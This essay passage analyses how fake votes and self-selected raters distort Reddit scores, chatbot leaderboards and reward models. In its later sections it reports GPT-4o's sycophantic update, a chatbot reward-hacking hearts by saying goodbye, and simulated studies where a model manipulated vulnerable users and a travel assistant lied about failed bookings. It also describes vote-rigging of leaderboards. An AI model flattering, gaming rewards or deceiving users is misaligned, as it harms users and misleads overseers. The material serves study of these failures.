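According to the July post, users' exposure to spam also fell 20% in the first quarter of 2026, but press reports differ on the baseline. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) compares that quarter with the previous one, while The Star and Social Media Today compare it with the same quarter a year earlier. Either way, the figure measures exposure to spam, not votes, so it can't show whether vote manipulation is falling.

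It is hard to judge whether 2 million is a lot, because Reddit doesn't publish its total number of votes. Reddit's summary of its transparency report for July to December 2025 gives figures for removed posts, comments and messages, but not for revoked votes. According to the summary, users created 2.2 billion posts and comments in those six months, or about 12 million a day. If the pace has stayed similar, Reddit revokes roughly one vote for every six new posts or comments. Fake votes at that rate would hardly matter if they were spread evenly, but the people who cast them presumably target particular items.

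By Mills's figures, Reddit's anti-cheating code rejected about a fifth of all votes on posts in March 2009, the only month with the data needed to calculate this rate. The rate may be very different now.

Reddit has also begun asking accounts that behave suspiciously, for instance by posting too quickly, to prove that a person is behind them. It may restrict accounts that fail. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* quotes the company as saying that it is "not conducting sitewide human verification." Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. It labels permitted bots as apps and forbids automated account creation.

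These measures should make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts. They do much less to stop paid voters and raiders, who are human and would pass the check. Ranking that rewards approval from people who usually disagree might help with a raid from one side, but it would need to tell the sides apart.

### How many fake votes remain?

A count of revoked votes covers only the fake votes that Reddit caught. If it revokes *R* votes a day, all of them fake, and catches a share *d* of the fake votes, the number it misses is

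$$\text{missed} = R \times \frac{1-d}{d}.$$

With *R* at 2 million, the answer depends almost entirely on *d*:

| Share of fake votes caught | Fake votes cast per day | Fake votes missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1 million | 0.1 million |
| 80% | 2.5 million | 0.5 million |
| 50% | 4 million | 2 million |
| 20% | 10 million | 8 million |

A rise in revoked votes is just as ambiguous. Suppose people cast 2.5 million fake votes a day and Reddit improves its detection from 50% to 80%. It then revokes 2 million a day instead of 1.25 million, and misses 0.5 million instead of 1.25 million. But if detection stays at 50% and the number of fake votes doubles from 2 million to 4 million a day, Reddit also ends up revoking 2 million, while the number it misses rises from 1 million to 2 million.

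Reddit attributes the growth in the spam it catches to better tools rather than more spam. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it from the counts. Some of the revoked votes may also be genuine, in which case revoking them removes real opinions.

A platform could estimate how many fake votes it misses by comparing two detection methods that work in different ways. Suppose one catches 1,000 fake votes, the other catches 800, and 400 are on both lists. The first method caught 400 of the second's 800, or half. If it catches half of all fake votes, there are 2,000. The two methods together caught 1,400, so both missed about 600. The estimate is too low if some fake votes are so convincing that both methods tend to miss them, which is quite likely with paid human voters. The comparison requires records of individual votes, which only the platform has.

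### Fake votes in old data

A public dataset usually stores the score a post or comment had when it was collected, so the stored score doesn't change if Reddit later revokes votes. Suppose an archive records one answer at 45 and another at 40, and Reddit then revokes 30 of the first answer's upvotes as fake. On Reddit the first answer now has 15 points and ranks below the second, but a developer who builds preference pairs from the archive will still label the first answer as better.

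Collecting the scores again would account for votes that were later revoked, but not for the genuine votes that the fake ones attracted. It also would not help with anything that has since disappeared from the site.

Reddit's own defences have distorted old data too. When the site still displayed separate totals for upvotes and downvotes, its vote fuzzing added fake downvotes, which affected very popular posts the most. Chad Birch, a Reddit employee, told users that posts near the top of the site all seemed to drift towards "55 percent like it", The Daily Dot reported. Anyone who took those percentages at face value would conclude that users were almost evenly divided about the most popular posts.

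In December 2016 Reddit dropped some old anti-cheating rules and recalculated the scores of earlier posts, many of which went up. Robertson (2016) explains in *Reddit upvotes and downvotes are about to be less fictional* that the rules had sometimes lowered scores so sharply that posts seemed to be under attack. One user described points repeatedly dropping by half. A researcher who searches older data for sudden falls may therefore mistake Reddit's corrections for raids. Two archives of the same post can also disagree because one predates the recalculation.

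Some vote fuzzing remains, and it hinders honest investigators as well as cheats. Bitcoin Magazine's *A Closer Look at Reddit Vote Manipulation About Bitcoin* describes this problem in the case of a moderator who tried to find suspicious votes from outside.

### Votes on chatbot leaderboards

Public rankings of AI models face the same problem. Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two randomly chosen models, asks which is better, and ranks the models by the votes. The site doesn't name the models until people have voted, which ought to make favouritism difficult.

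In January 2025, two groups of researchers tested how well that protection worked, using offline copies to avoid contaminating the real ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could change a model's place if the site had no bot protection or similar defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that a few hundred new votes could be enough; five hundred would be about 0.03% of the total. A large number of genuine votes gives little protection when two models have nearly equal ratings, because a small change can swap them.

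Neither experiment shows that anyone has rigged the real leaderboard. The first group worked with the leaderboard's developers on defences that substantially raise the cost of an attack, and the site was also adding logins and tests to tell people from bots. The second group tried several defences and found that stronger ones were still needed.

Such defences can also change who votes. Some visitors will leave when a site asks them to log in, and those who stay may prefer different answers from those who leave. A leaderboard could then have fewer fake votes but a less representative set of genuine ones.

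## What do reward models trained on forum votes learn?

To train a reward model on forum votes, developers must first decide when a difference in votes makes one response better than another. They have used several rules, and two reasonable rules can label the same pair of responses in opposite ways.

### From scores to labels

On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, users vote answers up or down, and the person who asked the question can accept one answer. Askell and colleagues turned these reactions into a grade for each answer:

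$$\text{grade} = \text{round}\left(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\right) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if accepted} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Answers with a negative vote total got a grade of −1. For each question, the researchers picked two answers with different grades and labelled the higher-graded one as better, which produced 5.8 million training pairs.

The logarithm shrinks large differences. Every unaccepted answer with 45 to 89 upvotes scores 6, so answers with 45 and 89 tie and can't form a pair. An unaccepted answer with 44 upvotes rounds down to 5, so it can be paired with one that has 45. Acceptance by the person who asked adds a full point, about as much as doubling the upvotes, so it can outweigh dozens of votes.

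*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by Alibaba's Qwen team, also used Stack Exchange but counted acceptance as one extra upvote. Suppose an accepted answer has 30 upvotes and another answer has 40. The accepted answer wins 6 to 5 under the logarithmic rule but loses 31 to 40 under the WorldPM rule. Both rules are defensible, because the person who asked knows whether the answer solved the problem, while the voters may be better judges of whether it is correct.

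For Reddit, Askell and colleagues labelled the comment with more upvotes as better. They made 1.1 million pairs from about 50 subreddits they considered high-quality. They excluded bots, deleted comments and one subreddit of moral verdicts that overlapped with a test they planned to use. They didn't control for timing, so a comment posted ten minutes after the question could beat a better one posted five hours later just because more people saw it.

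### What the Stanford rule removes

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP, tries to remove that advantage. It contains 385,000 preferences from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. As Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, describe the rule, a comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than the other one and still has the higher score. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that this avoids a bias towards older posts. (*Data Checklist* (2024) gives the condition the other way round, with the preferred comment "written no later than" the other. That version would favour older comments, which is the opposite of the stated aim.)

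Suppose someone posts a question at 9:00 and gets three comments:

| Comment | Posted | Score | Readers who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:10 | 45 | 900 |
| B | 11:00 | 12 | 600 |
| C | 11:30 | 60 | 3,000 |

The rule discards the pair of A and B because A had almost two extra hours to collect votes. It keeps the pair of A and C and labels C as preferred. C had less time than A and still scored higher, so extra time can't explain its lead.

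The last column, which SHP does not include, suggests a different explanation. A gained one point for every 20 readers and C only one for every 50. Perhaps C got a few quick upvotes, later readers followed them, and C was at the top of the page when the post reached a much larger audience. Herding and position would then have put C ahead even though A appealed to a larger share of the people who saw it. The rule also labels C as better than B, although each gained one point for every 50 readers.

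The rule doesn't correct for voter selection either. If people who prefer careful answers such as A rarely vote, A will score too low whether it appears at 9:10 or at noon.

Discarding pairs can still make the labels more accurate. Suppose readers would prefer the later comment in 500 of 1,000 pairs and the earlier comment in the other 500. Suppose also that the later comment gets the higher score in 60% of the pairs where readers would prefer it and in 15% of the rest. Labelling every pair by score gives 725 correct labels, or about 73%. The Stanford rule keeps only the 375 pairs in which the later comment scored higher, and it labels 300 of them correctly, or 80%.

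### How unequal turnout changes a reward

Reward models usually learn from labelled pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula. Written out in full, it gives the probability that people prefer A to B as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

Solving for the gap gives

$$R_A - R_B = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A. If 60% prefer A, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is 0.41.

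An idealised case shows the effect of voter selection. Suppose every reader compares A with B, and a share *q* prefer A. Those who prefer A vote for A at rate $p_A$, those who prefer B vote for B at rate $p_B$, and the developer treats each vote as one comparison. As with upvotes and downvotes, the odds of A among the votes are then the odds among readers, $q/(1-q)$, multiplied by $p_A/p_B$.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed votes as probable as possible. If a share *s* of the votes are for A, this means minimising

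$$-s\log P - (1-s)\log(1-P),$$

which is smallest when *P* equals *s*. The model therefore reproduces the odds among the votes, and the learned gap is

$$R_A - R_B = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

The term with *q* is the gap the developer wants. The term with the two voting rates is an error that is zero only if both sides vote at the same rate. Suppose 60% of readers prefer A, and the voting rates are those from the comment that 10,000 people read, 2% for readers who prefer A and 5% for the rest. The gap is then 0.41 − 0.92 = −0.51, so the model's estimate is that 37.5% of people prefer A.

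The number of votes does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them would not shrink the error.

Reward models predict rewards from text rather than learning a separate gap for each pair, so some of the errors cancel. If the ratio of voting rates varies from pair to pair for reasons unrelated to the text, the model averages over it, and its predictions mainly become less confident. But errors associated with a recognisable style do not cancel. Suppose half of readers prefer sarcastic answers and half prefer plain ones, but 4% of those who prefer sarcasm vote, compared with 2% of the others. The model will learn to add log 2, or 0.69, to the reward of a sarcastic answer, and will predict that 67% of people prefer it. Training on more pairs would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

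The error equals log $p_A$ minus log $p_B$. If each voting rate depends only on which answer the voters prefer, the model can absorb the whole error by adding the logarithm of that rate to the answer's reward. The Bradley-Terry formula then fits the skewed votes as well as it would fit votes from everyone, so the model's fit would not reveal the problem.

### Where real labels differ

Developers compare the scores of two comments after forum users have voted, but the voters did not choose between the comments. They may have upvoted both or seen only one. The scores also depend on how many people saw each comment.

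Most labelling rules then record only which of two comments scored higher. A small difference in turnout may leave the label unchanged, while a slightly larger one reverses it. Suppose the comment with 60% approval, which scored −80, is compared with a bland comment that another 10,000 people read. Half of them like it, and 3% of each side vote. The bland comment scores 0, so the developer wrongly labels it as better.

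The log-ratio therefore shows which way unequal turnout tends to push the rewards of a model trained on such labels, but not the exact size of the error. It also shows why extra data does not remove the effect.

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, used a method closer to the idealised case. They illustrate it with four SHP comments, from a thread about reducing the sugar in recipes, that have scores of 101, 15, 14 and 9. Ordinary training treats 15 against 14 as just as clear a preference as 101 against 9. Their method, vote-based preference optimization, instead trains the model towards the probability

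$$\frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two scores and *c* sets how many votes it takes to move the estimate away from 50%. When *c* is 1, the target is 0.91 for 101 against 9, and 0.52 for 15 against 14.

This treats near-ties sensibly, but it assumes each score is the number of people who chose that comment. As Cho and colleagues note, a score in SHP is upvotes minus downvotes plus one, so it can hide a divided vote. Exposure also affects the target directly. If *c* is small compared with the scores, the target gap in rewards is about log($v_1/v_2$), so doubling a comment's audience adds about 0.69 to its reward without any change in opinion.

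Cho and colleagues tested the weighting with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so unequal turnout affects it in the same way. An AI judge compared each trained model with its version from before preference training. With ordinary DPO, LLaMA 7B won only 42.1% of the comparisons on SHP questions, so training on the votes had made it worse. Weighting by votes raised that to 51.8%. For Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model, the change from 52.9% to 53.4% was well within the margin of error. The weighting seems to prevent some of the damage from treating every narrow lead as decisive, but it also gives more influence to wide leads, including those that come from exposure.

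### Do Reddit votes match other people's choices?

Wang and colleagues compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. They then tested how often each version picked the better of two AI-written answers, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Training data | Agreement with people's choices on Chatbot Arena | Tests with a correct answer | RewardBench |
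|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange's mathematics site only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Reddit data was clearly the worst source for predicting people's choices, at only five points above guessing. But it did better than Quora data on RewardBench, a mixed set of tests covering chat, reasoning and safety.

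Those choices came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who also decide whether to vote. The 55.1% therefore measures how well the preferences of Reddit's voters predict those of another self-selected group, and neither group is a sample of the public.

Voter selection may contribute to the gap between Reddit and Stack Exchange, but the forums differ in many other ways. Stack Exchange has stricter moderation, which Wang and colleagues credit for its more reliable data, and its users vote on answers to definite questions. Many Reddit threads are closer to conversation, where a joke can get more votes than an explanation. Data from the mathematics site did as well as data from all of Stack Exchange, which suggests that the site's voters reward general qualities such as clarity and completeness. Isolating the effect of voter selection would require different groups to vote on the same answers.

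A more recent comparison is even less favourable to Reddit votes. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on preference data from several sources and used an AI judge to compare the results with reference answers. Models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of commissioned human judgments, improved once they had enough of it. All three models trained on the Reddit-based SHP levelled off or fell below the untrained model. Neither limiting the range of subjects nor filtering pairs by score closed the gap, and the researchers suspect that the Reddit scores themselves are the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had listed SHP among the human-labelled datasets it called the gold standard for alignment. Researchers still use SHP, for example in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), which combines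 it with Stack Exchange votes.

The scores may not be the only problem. Banerjee and colleagues first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, which in SHP are Reddit comments, and then tested it on requests to an AI assistant. A model that had learned to write like a Reddit user might lose to a polished reference answer even if every label were correct.

Sidahmed and colleagues got a better result with SHP by training a reward model on its votes, then using that model to score answers that a second model wrote during its own training. An AI judge preferred the second model's answers to a baseline's 63% of the time. That fits the idea that imitating Reddit comments did some of the damage, though the two studies also used different models and judges.

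### Do more votes or wider margins help?

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors. The largest also got better at recognising correct answers in mathematics, code and general knowledge. But on subjective tests, where people or an AI model had picked the answer they preferred, more data soon stopped helping and sometimes made the results worse.

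An error that extra votes cannot shrink would produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, with some evidence. Early in training, their model was right about 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer and 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more training, its accuracy improved on the pairs where the shorter answer won and held steady on the rest, so it was relying less on length. Chatbot Arena visitors, whose votes labelled one of the tests, and GPT-4, which labelled another, tended to favour long, heavily formatted answers. A model that stopped rewarding length would therefore score worse on those tests even if its judgment of content had improved.

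When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model generally beat the 7-billion one on subjective tests, as this explanation predicts. But adding more data still did not help, and they leave the reason open. Stack Exchange voters may want different things from the people behind the tests. The researchers had no information about who voted, so they could not check this.

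Their data also bear on whether wide vote margins give better labels. If wrong labels came mainly from luck, pairs separated by many votes should train a better model than pairs separated by one or two. The results were mixed. Training on pairs one or two votes apart led to 63.1% agreement with Chatbot Arena visitors, compared with 62.5% for pairs at least 11 votes apart. The wide-margin pairs did better on RewardBench, by 85.2% to 79.9%, but worse on another benchmark. These results weaken the case for weighting pairs by their margin. They are also consistent with much of the error being systematic, since unequal turnout and exposure can produce large margins as well as small ones. But narrow margins might also work well because errors from luck tend to average out over hundreds of thousands of pairs.

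Another possible remedy is to remove pairs on which an existing reward model disagrees with the voters. Filtering Quora data this way raised the trained model's agreement with Chatbot Arena visitors from 60.2% to 62.2%, and the gains on other tests were larger. Wang and colleagues then trained a model only on Stack Exchange pairs that the filter strongly rejected. It agreed with the visitors 37.3% of the time, so its predictions would have been right 62.7% of the time if reversed.

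Wang and colleagues conclude that the rejected pairs express genuine preferences that conflict with the others, and that developers should not assume such data are noise. This test doesn't support that conclusion. The filter selected those pairs because their labels were the opposite of its predictions, so a model trained on them would learn the opposite of those predictions even if the labels had come from luck or exposure. But Wang and colleagues are right that filtering trains the new model to copy the preferences learned by the old one. Anyone using the filtered data to study a forum's norms would therefore be measuring what the people who supplied the filter's training data approve of, instead of what the forum's voters approve of.

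### Votes as a starting point

Votes seem more useful as training data when training on commissioned judgments follows. Wang and colleagues further trained their largest vote-trained model on about 7,000 expert comparisons. Its agreement with Chatbot Arena visitors was 66.7%, compared with 64.8% for a model trained without the votes. With 800,000 comparisons instead of 7,000, the advantage fell to less than one percentage point.

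Askell and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2021, and their experiments suggest why it is limited. They compared training on ranked pairs with a simpler method, in which the model learned only to label the winner good and the loser bad. The simpler method was 5 points more accurate after further training on 500 pairs from the target task, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000. They think a model trained on rankings learns a detailed ordering that it later has to "unscramble" because the new task ranks things differently. If so, the model benefited from learning the general difference between good and bad responses from the votes, but learning their finer ordering made it harder to adapt to the new task.

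Training on the preference labels alone also transferred badly. It helped when the later dataset was very small, but with more data the model ended up worse than one that had not been trained on the votes. The votes helped consistently only when the researchers also trained the model to predict the text of the better response. They hypothesize that training on labels alone encourages a model to rely on trivial features such as length or the frequency of certain words. *Data Checklist* supports part of this for SHP, where length provides some, but not all, of the information a model can use to predict the labels.

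### Does a Reddit reward make models less truthful?

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) studied the effect of using a reward model trained on Reddit to train other models. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of its parent's, to allow for the size of the community. A reply with 4 points therefore counts as rewarding under a comment with 10 points, but not under one with 100. They trained a small reward model on about 360,000 examples, then used it to train six language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs with higher rewards. Each model went through this training twice, once with ordinary chat prompts and once with Reddit conversations.

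With the chat prompts, all six models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Falcon-7B, for example, fell from −21.6 to −35.1 on a scale where higher is better. Scores on a separate test of general knowledge hardly changed. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy, since these models had not been trained on Reddit text.

That is plausible, because a confident and popular falsehood can easily outscore a careful correction. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers did not train the same models against a reward from another source, so they can't rule out that this kind of training lowers the score whatever the reward. They also write in their summary that factuality fell in every condition, but with Reddit conversations it fell in only three models and rose in the three Pythia models. Two of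 those Pythia models, one about 14 times the size of the other, started at −17.5 and −23.2 and both finished at −5.4. It would be surprising if they had become equally truthful, so the scores may partly reflect something else, such as how likely each model is to produce the test's wording.

The Reddit reward also had good effects. After training on chat prompts, all six models recognised humour slightly better and five of the six produced less toxic text. Voter selection could help explain any loss of truthfulness, for instance if people who check facts vote less often than people who enjoy a good story. The experiment can't test this because it has no information about voters, and the same result could occur if every reader voted and most preferred the story.

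### Why predicting votes is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on votes it has not seen. Goyal and colleagues did this for *VASTU*, the collection of older Reddit comments labelled by score. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Model | AUROC |
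|---|---|
| Ranking by lack of toxicity | 0.45 |
| DialogRPT | 0.59 |
| Best prompted language model (GPT-4o) | 0.62 |
| Best model trained on each subreddit's own votes | 0.74 |

DialogRPT is an earlier model trained on Reddit data to predict comment scores. Its weak result suggests that what does well across Reddit is a poor guide to what does well in a particular subreddit. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

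The labels were easier to predict than ordinary votes would be. Goyal and colleagues labeled a comment high if its score was above the 95th percentile for its subreddit and low if it was below the 70th, and left out everything in between. Even so, the best model misranked about a quarter of the pairs. The low group must also include comments that hardly anyone saw.

A reward model that predicts votes imperfectly may still have learned a norm. If quality decided half of all comparisons and luck decided the rest, a model that measured quality perfectly would predict only 75% of them correctly.

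High accuracy doesn't show that a reward model has learned what voters value. Sidahmed and colleagues' reward model predicted 83.2% of the labels in SHP correctly, but the preferred comment in SHP is always the later one, so a program could get every label right from the posting times alone. The text may also contain hints of timing that a reward model could use, such as references to earlier comments.

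A model can also predict voters well and still misjudge readers. Suppose most voters and most readers prefer the same comment in 70% of pairs. A model that predicted the voters' choices perfectly would match the readers in only 70% of pairs. A model that was right about voters 83% of the time would match the readers in about 63%, if its mistakes were unrelated to where the two groups disagree. Testing on more votes could not reveal this, because those votes come from the same voters as the training data.

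Scott and Roberts found that a reward model can get better at predicting karma without improving the behaviour of models trained with it. When they gave their reward model the subreddit name and time of posting as well as the text, its AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.77. But Falcon-1B trained with this version had a toxicity score of 0.100, compared with 0.041 for the text-only version and 0.058 before any training. It was also more inclined to agree with whatever the user believed. Scott and Roberts think the reward model learned a shortcut, since subreddit and time help predict karma but have nothing to do with whether a reply suits the conversation. They tested only two models, and the results for the other, Pythia-1B, were mixed.

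Researchers can screen out some misleading predictors. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts with real-world judgments, including Reddit upvotes and Stack Exchange votes, and tested for misleading predictors such as the time of day. They then compared models trained directly on the texts and judgments with models limited to criteria written in words or code. The directly trained models predicted the judgments better. Of the kinds of shared preference, written criteria captured community votes least well.

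Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out some rival explanations for that extra accuracy but have not shown that it reflects tacit knowledge, meaning unwritten norms that members of a community follow but can't easily explain. A model would also learn a taste that is common among voters and rare among other readers, just as it learns a norm. Their screening can't detect such a taste because it concerns the texts and how people posted them.

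Asking readers who rarely vote to choose between the same comments would help to separate the two. If a reward model trained on votes predicted their choices as well as it predicts the votes, there would be much less reason to worry about who had voted.

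## What changes when people react to an AI system's own answers?

Developers can also collect reactions to their own systems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers, and some also offer emoji. The person who asked the question rates the answer, and usually nobody else sees the answer or its rating.

Reactions to an AI system's own answers avoid several problems with forum votes. Users see no score that might sway them, no ranking gives popular answers more exposure and so more votes, and outsiders can't send voters to a private conversation as they can to a public thread or leaderboard. The company also knows how many answers it showed, so it can calculate a participation rate. But very few users react, and the chatbot's behaviour affects which of them do. The rater also wrote the prompt, so an answer can win approval by agreeing with what the rater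 already believes.

### How many people react, and who?

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that about 31% of users of BlenderBot, Meta's experimental chatbot, gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues give a figure for the heart emoji, or "Love Reaction", in Meta's later chatbot, Meta AI.

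| Chatbot | Reaction | Share of answers | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | Thumbs up or down | 4.8% | 19% |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% | 2% |
| Meta AI | Heart | 0.1% | – |

Many of BlenderBot's visitors presumably came to try it out, so the two lower figures are probably a better guide to products that people use every day.

How satisfied users appear depends on what the company counts. Hearts can only be positive, while BlenderBot's thumbs were almost evenly split, at 2.6% up and 2.2% down. Written messages are more negative. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the developers' messages and found that about 7% were negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and suggests that this is because satisfied users often just leave.

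Much less is known about who reacts. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63% were men, but the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users and includes few people who had never given feedback. It may also have attracted unusually keen raters, since 53% of those who had used the buttons said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, whereas only 2% of conversations at Google received feedback.

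The mix of raters can also change as the chatbot changes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from late 2024 to late 2025, and found that signs of vulnerability in users became more common. One possible reason is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complain about them and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 ratings a day about wrong answers and 10 about personal advice. If an update halves the first number, personal advice rises from 10% of ratings to 18%, even though nobody is using the chatbot differently. The researchers could not distinguish this explanation from others, such as users becoming more willing to disclose their problems.

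A company that trains on these ratings may therefore create a new feedback loop. If the ratings make the chatbot warmer, it may attract more people who want warmth, and their ratings then shape the next version.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

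OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

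OpenAI said that user feedback contributed to the flattery, which is a weaker claim than saying that the thumbs ratings caused it. The company called its assessment early, and its account includes no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward. Still, the admission deserves weight because OpenAI had access to the training data and some reason to play down a flaw in its methods.

OpenAI's tests also failed to catch the sycophancy. None of its checks before release tested for it, and its automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of a small group of users trying the new version with that of other users. The measures included thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their thumbs will also look good in a test that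 counts thumbs. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later account, it announced that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more attention to expert testers and an optional trial phase for users.

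OpenAI then changed the reward as well. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy while training GPT-5 and used the score as a reward signal. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were less common from the main GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI does not say in its discussion of sycophancy whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings remained part of the reward, but it does say that GPT-5's router, which chooses a model for each question, learns partly from how often users prefer the responses.

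### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta's study is more detailed because Han and colleagues varied how much the reactions counted. They first trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, using 100,000 examples with a heart and 900,000 without. Users normally give a heart to 0.1% of Meta AI's answers, so it would take about 100 million answers to collect 100,000 hearts.

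They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on the heart reward | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
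| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

With the highest weight, hearts rose by 28%. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. This version scored 16% lower on helpfulness, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the model maintained helpfulness and safety. The version with a 9.7% gain in hearts lost much less helpfulness, but its gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

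The "bye" column shows an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way the developers didn't intend. Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive one. The model trained most heavily on hearts began to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. In one case it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

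As with forum votes, unequal turnout could produce this even if users like farewells no more than other answers. Suppose an explanation and a farewell each please 60% of users. If 0.15% of pleased users react in the middle of a conversation and 0.3% at the end, the explanation gets a heart 0.09% of the time and the farewell 0.18%. The reward model is trained only on those rates, so it learns to score farewells as twice as good. It also treats every answer without a heart as a negative example, although most users who like an answer never react.

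Hearts were a poor measure of some other qualities too. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. It was also bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

### Learning whom to please

A reward model trained on forum votes usually learns one standard for all readers, but a chatbot can learn to treat users differently because it sees what each of them writes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a small minority of users rewards harmful answers.

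Researchers used language models to play a chatbot's users and rate its answers. In one setting, a user told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most simulated users rated sound advice highly, but a "gameable" minority preferred encouragement. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama 3 8B on these ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice.

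The model could treat users differently, so the other 98% did not outvote the minority. Suppose 98 of 100 users reward sound advice and 2 reward encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 good ratings, giving everyone encouragement earns 2, and giving each group what it rewards earns 100. A low average rate of bad feedback is therefore no protection if the model can tell from the conversation who gives it. In the main experiment, the descriptions of the gameable users hinted that they were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

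Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training material, hardly reduced the harm. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a second setting, a travel assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little, and did not change at all when only 2% of the therapy users were gameable.

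These users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people give it. Later research has begun to examine that question.

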